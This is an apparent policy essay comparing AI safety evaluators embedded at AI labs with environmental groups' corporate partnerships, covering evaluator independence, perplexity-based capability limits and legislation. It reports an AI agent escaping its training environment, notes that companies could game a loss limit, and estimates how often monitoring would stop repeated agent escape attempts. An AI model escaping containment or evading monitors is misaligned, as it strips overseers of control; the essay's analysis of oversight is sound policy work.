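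The blogger Gyges (2026) makes a more detailed case in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concluding that it is not. Gyges was responding to Amodei's September essay, which compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors governments place inside big banks. Bank supervisors work for the government, and a bank cannot remove them. METR has no such authority, and its staff know that Anthropic could end their access if they caused too much trouble.

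Gyges also doubts that METR is independent. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties like these would have to withdraw from an audit. The free use of models is also worth money, perhaps millions of dollars.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, made the 2017 grant and also funded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. Coefficient's main funders have invested in Anthropic. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR has mostly cut its financial tie to Coefficient, but it received $10 million from a program that Coefficient had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects that the donors always meant this money for METR but concedes that there is no proof.

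Despite these connections, METR has not gone easy on Anthropic so far. It published an unflattering review that Anthropic had the power to block, and it told readers when Anthropic removed evidence. Friendship could still affect which questions METR asks or how it words its answers, and its published work would not reveal that. A second evaluator with different funders and no friends at the company would be a useful check. Accenture has fewer social ties to Anthropic but takes its money.

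Gyges calls the plan a "fig leaf," and his point about numbers is hard to dismiss. The six METR employees at Anthropic are about a sixth of METR's staff of about 35, and Anthropic employs thousands. Six people can examine a few important claims closely, but they cannot watch a whole company. METR staff have argued that companies' unwillingness to share information limits them more than their own numbers do, but that argument was easier to accept when they had little access.

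The evaluators partly agree with this criticism. METR staff have said they do not want to safetywash by accident, and have tried to correct the impression that METR officially oversees the big companies and would warn everyone of trouble. Transluce says inside assessments cannot replace other kinds of public oversight. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore the findings. Apollo insisted on the right to explain its limits publicly before it agreed to work at OpenAI.

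This honesty helps careful readers but may not help much with the public, because most people will hear that independent experts work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and few will read about the exceptions. The evaluators' better argument is that having no outside evaluation would be worse. Without METR, readers of Anthropic's August report would have had only the company's word that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of 2.

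PauseAI's objection is strongest where a finding has no consequences. METR can publish its view that a company may have crossed a warning threshold, but it cannot make the company slow down. Reports can persuade legislators to act, as NPR's account of the November findings suggests, but they can also lead legislators to think that somebody is already handling the problem. It is too early to tell which effect will be larger, because the first reports under the new OpenAI agreements have not appeared.

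*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy institute GovAI, recommends that the companies go further, with continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every three months, and a clear procedure for raising serious concerns. OpenAI's six-week and four-month pilots do not provide continuous assessment. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, which is in early talks to evaluate Anthropic, says evaluators' methods differ so much that their results are hard to compare.

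Only a government could require companies to give evaluators access. Anthropic favors public or pooled funding for evaluators, and it aims to propose by December 15, 2026, how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

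## Where the comparison with AI safety holds and where it fails

People in AI safety often compare their movement with environmentalism, but they draw different lessons from the comparison. In *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, published on Astral Codex Ten in August 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander likened AI safety to an imagined "fossil fuel community" in which people from Exxon and Greenpeace go to the same parties, and Greta Thunberg might get bored of protesting and become a coal baron.

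Readers kept asking Alexander why the AI safety movement wasn't as hostile to AI companies as environmentalists are to oil companies. He called the case for turning on the companies "pretty slim, actually." He argued that a shaming campaign would mostly hurt the companies sensitive to public criticism, which he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that less careful competitors, or China, would then take the lead. The movement might also lose the companies' safety teams, its access to their latest models and the goodwill of AI researchers.

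Jeffrey Heninger's four 2024 posts for AI Impacts focus more on politicians than on companies. The first, *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan*, compares the partisanship of American environmentalism with that of other issues, other countries and earlier decades. *Was Partisanship Good for the Environmental Movement?* notes that the Senate unanimously ratified four environmental treaties in the 1970s and 1980s, then refused to ratify four that the United States signed between 1989 and 2001. Heninger thinks environmentalists could have avoided this if they had sought out rising Republicans while they were allying with Al Gore. *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism* urges AI safety groups to make friends in both parties and stay out of unrelated controversies.

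EDF did much of what Heninger recommends. It helped a Republican White House write the acid rain bill, but two decades later only eight House Republicans voted for the climate bill EDF supported. One group's relationships with Republicans were evidently not enough to keep the party's support. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* puts more of the blame on industries that felt threatened and spent heavily to make climate look like a left-wing cause. Heninger also thinks the companies are more to blame, but he was writing about choices that activists control.

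*Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (Leicht, 2025) opposes a mass movement because experts keep changing their minds about which AI policies would help. Protesters who had organized around a pause at GPT-4's level of ability would now be stuck with an unworkable demand. Leicht prefers expert advocacy, along with small groups that speak for people such as artists or workers.

### Tons of sulfur and perplexity

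Smokestack monitors measured sulfur dioxide in tons, but AI risk has no comparable unit. Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* (2023) notes that scientists can measure warming objectively but not the danger from AI, and that success may look like one more year without a disaster. Leicht makes a similar complaint. AI safety campaigners have no measure like road deaths, which road safety campaigners can still count after switching from seat belts to speed limits.

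In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers first train a model to predict an enormous collection of text, a stage called pretraining. They then calculate perplexity from the probability the model assigns to each successive word in text it has not seen.

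Suppose those probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 for three words. Their product is 1/64, and its cube root, a kind of average, is 1/4. The perplexity is 4, so the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Researchers often use its logarithm, called pretraining loss, which ranks models in the same order.

Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, turned this into a policy proposal on November 30, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit. But according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what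 would happen to a company that broke it. The acid rain law specified its limits, who would check compliance, and the penalties for violations.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he published Anthropic's loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but he saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit. First, it leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. The table gives his examples, all OpenAI models, as reported in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) and by Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

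| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's score for overall capability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower (better) than o3 | 137 |

A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Kaplan's second objection is that a company could easily avoid the limit by changing its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as good. His third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to make models act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

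EDF had objected to a similar gap in the White House's first acid rain bill, which had no cap. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), estimated how large the gap would be for AI. He found that among publicly downloadable reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability still rose about half as fast as it did among the best such models overall. If that also holds for the leading companies' private models, which Ivanov doubts anyone can assume, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

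That would still be a large effect for one number. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that companies' scores are hard to compare because companies train on different data and break text into different pieces. He welcomed the figures anyway, as did several METR employees. Kaplan wants companies to also track how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

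Sulfur tonnage was also an imperfect measure, since a ton did more harm near a city than in a desert. But a utility with a working monitor could not easily report fewer tons without emitting fewer. Until AI has a measure about as hard to cheat, nobody can write an AI law as simple as the acid rain program's.

A defender of access would reply that nobody can develop such a measure without the companies' data. EDF's methane research partly supports this. Researchers needed the gas companies' consent at first, but later corrected their estimate with measurements that required nobody's permission. Outsiders can test a released AI model in much the same way, but they cannot observe one that a company has not released. Safety groups therefore need access more than EDF did, and will find it harder to discover when access has misled them.

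### Changing the box or stopping the product

McDonald's gave up its foam box and kept selling hamburgers. An AI company could similarly meet some of the requests safety groups make, such as better monitoring of AI agents or a more candid risk report, and keep building models. PauseAI's demand is more like asking McDonald's to stop selling hamburgers, because it would prevent a company from building its next model.

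Companies usually give in to a campaign when that costs less than holding out. A restaurant chain can estimate what cage-free eggs will cost, and a moderate-sized campaign can cost it more than that. An AI company that stops development while its competitors continue might lose most of its future business, and protests are very unlikely to cost it more than that. But fierce competition also makes small delays costly, so a campaign that threatened to cause one might win a modest safeguard.

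The benefits of AI also make restraint harder to argue for. A climate campaigner's 2026 essay, *Notes from the other existential risk*, observes that nobody claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer. Second Thoughts adds that clean energy eventually became cheap enough to win customers on price, and doubts that safe AI will ever have a similar advantage over unsafe AI. That doubt is too pessimistic about ordinary reliability, since few customers want an agent that breaks into other companies' computers. But a safeguard against a rare catastrophe may never pay for itself, and EDF's partnerships did little where the environmental choice cost more, as FedEx's hybrids did.

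OpenAI's leaders now sound more willing to accept limits. In 2023, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping AI far smarter than people would require "something like a global surveillance regime." In a November 2026 post, Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build such AI than surrender human control. OpenAI also says that in September it paused training and testing of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost," after an agent escaped from the closed environment where it was being trained. A company can evidently accept some competitive disadvantage without a law requiring it. But OpenAI decided when to pause and for how long, and Altman and Brockman's November post also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

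EDF sometimes won more than changes to packaging. It got TXU's buyers to drop plans for eight coal units, and it helped pass a law that bound every large power plant. A defender of access could argue that a shared limit on AI would work like that law, because a company loses much less by stopping if its competitors stop too. *Notes from the other existential risk* also points out that the world has billions of greenhouse gas emitters but only a handful of leading AI developers, so fewer parties would have to agree.

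This answer works only if somebody can enforce the agreement. EDF could delay TXU's buyers, and the EPA could fine utilities, but no outside evaluator can delay or fine an AI company. This difference weakens the case for voluntary partnerships and strengthens the case for using access to help write a law.

### Founders, friends and employees

People worried about AI helped found the leading AI companies, whereas environmentalists did not found Exxon. Alexander recounts that Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence and was an early advocate of AI safety. OpenAI's founders presented it as a way to protect humanity, and former OpenAI safety researchers started Anthropic. When Anthropic raised $580 million in its early days, most of the money came from rationalists and effective altruists, two overlapping communities that take the danger from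 AI very seriously.

People also move between AI safety organizations and AI companies, as Holden Karnofsky did when he went from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic. EDF's people had ties to industry too, but when Robert Stavins and Joseph Goffman left EDF, they went to Harvard and the Senate staff, respectively, rather than to utilities.

These ties make persuasion easier. For much of the climate movement's history, few people in the fossil fuel industry would admit there was a problem, whereas many AI researchers acknowledge that AI could be dangerous. An evaluator working with Anthropic may already know the people there and agree with them about the danger.

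Co-optation is also harder to detect when safety researchers help start AI companies. Observers can compare what EDF demanded before and after it began working with a company, but a researcher who helps start a company has worked with it from the beginning, so there is no earlier period to compare.

The history Alexander recounts is a reason to doubt his conclusion. He speculates that DeepMind's founders hoped to avoid a race by gathering the best researchers under one careful leadership. OpenAI's creation then "probably started a race" with DeepMind, and Anthropic became another competitor. At each step, people who feared careless AI development added a company to the race. His warning about handing the lead to worse companies may be correct in a particular case, but the same reasoning could justify helping almost any developer as long as another seems slightly worse.

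Safety-minded employees have some power because AI companies depend on people who are hard to replace, and a defender of access would say they can use it to change a company from within. But the clearest use of that power so far was in November 2023, when OpenAI's staff brought back Altman, and the dismissals of October 2026 have made dissent there look riskier.

### Law and protest in 1990 and 2026

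Around 1990, McDonald's faced protests and local bans on foam, and the utilities faced a president and a Senate leader who wanted to act on acid rain. EDF had created little of this pressure.

AI companies faced a friendlier White House in 2026. On September 29, President Trump and the heads of leading companies agreed to safety standards that include independent audits. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that compliance is voluntary and that Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) described the accord's terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

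Congress does not always do what the AI industry wants. In 2025, 99 senators voted to reject a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Leicht credits genuine popular opposition, including from the conservative activist Steve Bannon and Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn. So AI has not yet divided the parties as climate has, which supports Heninger's advice. But the vote only kept states free to regulate. Passing a national law that restricts the companies is much harder, as EDF learned in 2010.

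Organized protest against AI is much weaker than the environmental movement was in 1990. AI safety advocates have mostly played an "inside game," as Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* puts it. *Notes from the other existential risk* argues that a crisis rarely produces reform unless a movement keeps up the pressure and has policies ready. It cites the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, which caused shock and a debate about regulation before other news began to displace it. It is also harder to rally people against an unreleased model, which most of them will never see, than against a foam box that anyone could hold up.

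Leicht would not fill this gap with a mass movement. He accepts that radical groups can help moderate ones, but only if the public can tell them apart. In AI safety the same donors may fund both, so opponents could blame careful researchers for protesters' actions. His fear is plausible. Transformer reports that OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an activist allegedly made a threat, though PauseAI and another protest group, Stop AI, both condemned violence. Still, evaluators have little leverage without protesters.

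Evaluators can help create the pressure they lack, as METR did when its findings about Anthropic prompted calls for new laws. EDF likewise used its methane research to argue for rules, though in Colorado local fracking bans also helped. This lack of pressure is the difference between the two movements that AI safety groups have the best chance of changing.

### Time to correct mistakes

EDF could work slowly because the country had time to correct a weak policy. The acid rain program began nine years after Krupp's 1986 article, and its cap was too high, but later rules made up for that. Those rules came too late for the people who died from breathing fine particles in the meantime.

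Second Thoughts argues that most harm from AI may build up gradually, as warming gets a little worse with each tenth of a degree. The exception is AI that escapes human control. Nobody knows how capable a model would have to be to escape, and people might have no chance to correct the mistake. *Notes from the other existential risk* warns against focusing on a single moment of danger. Climate campaigners let people see the 1.5°C target as a point of no return, then had to explain in 2024, the first full year above it, that they had not lost. But both essays predict that AI will leave less time for learning than climate change has.

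The possibility of an irreversible failure changes the value of partial success. Halving sulfur emissions prevents very roughly half the damage, and the benefit lasts. Suppose instead that a company's monitoring has an independent 90% chance of stopping each attempt by its AI agents to escape. The chance of stopping 20 attempts in a row is then only about 12%. If the monitoring had a 99% chance of stopping each attempt, that would rise to about 82%. A modest safeguard may therefore only postpone a disaster, and a seemingly small improvement to it can be very valuable.

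Speed is also the best argument for access. Lorica reports that Pachocki expects AI to contribute to a burst of breakthroughs in how companies train AI as early as 2027. A law that took as long as the acid rain law would come far too late. OpenAI, by contrast, extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning within about three months of the Hugging Face break-in.

A company can drop a voluntary safeguard as quickly as it adopted it, and evaluators have little time to learn from a bad agreement. The shale center took years to fail, during which EDF could pursue binding rules in Colorado. OpenAI's proposal could give AI safety groups more time by making developers wait at each limit until their safeguards are adequate. This would require developers to agree on where to stop and let an outside party check that they have stopped.
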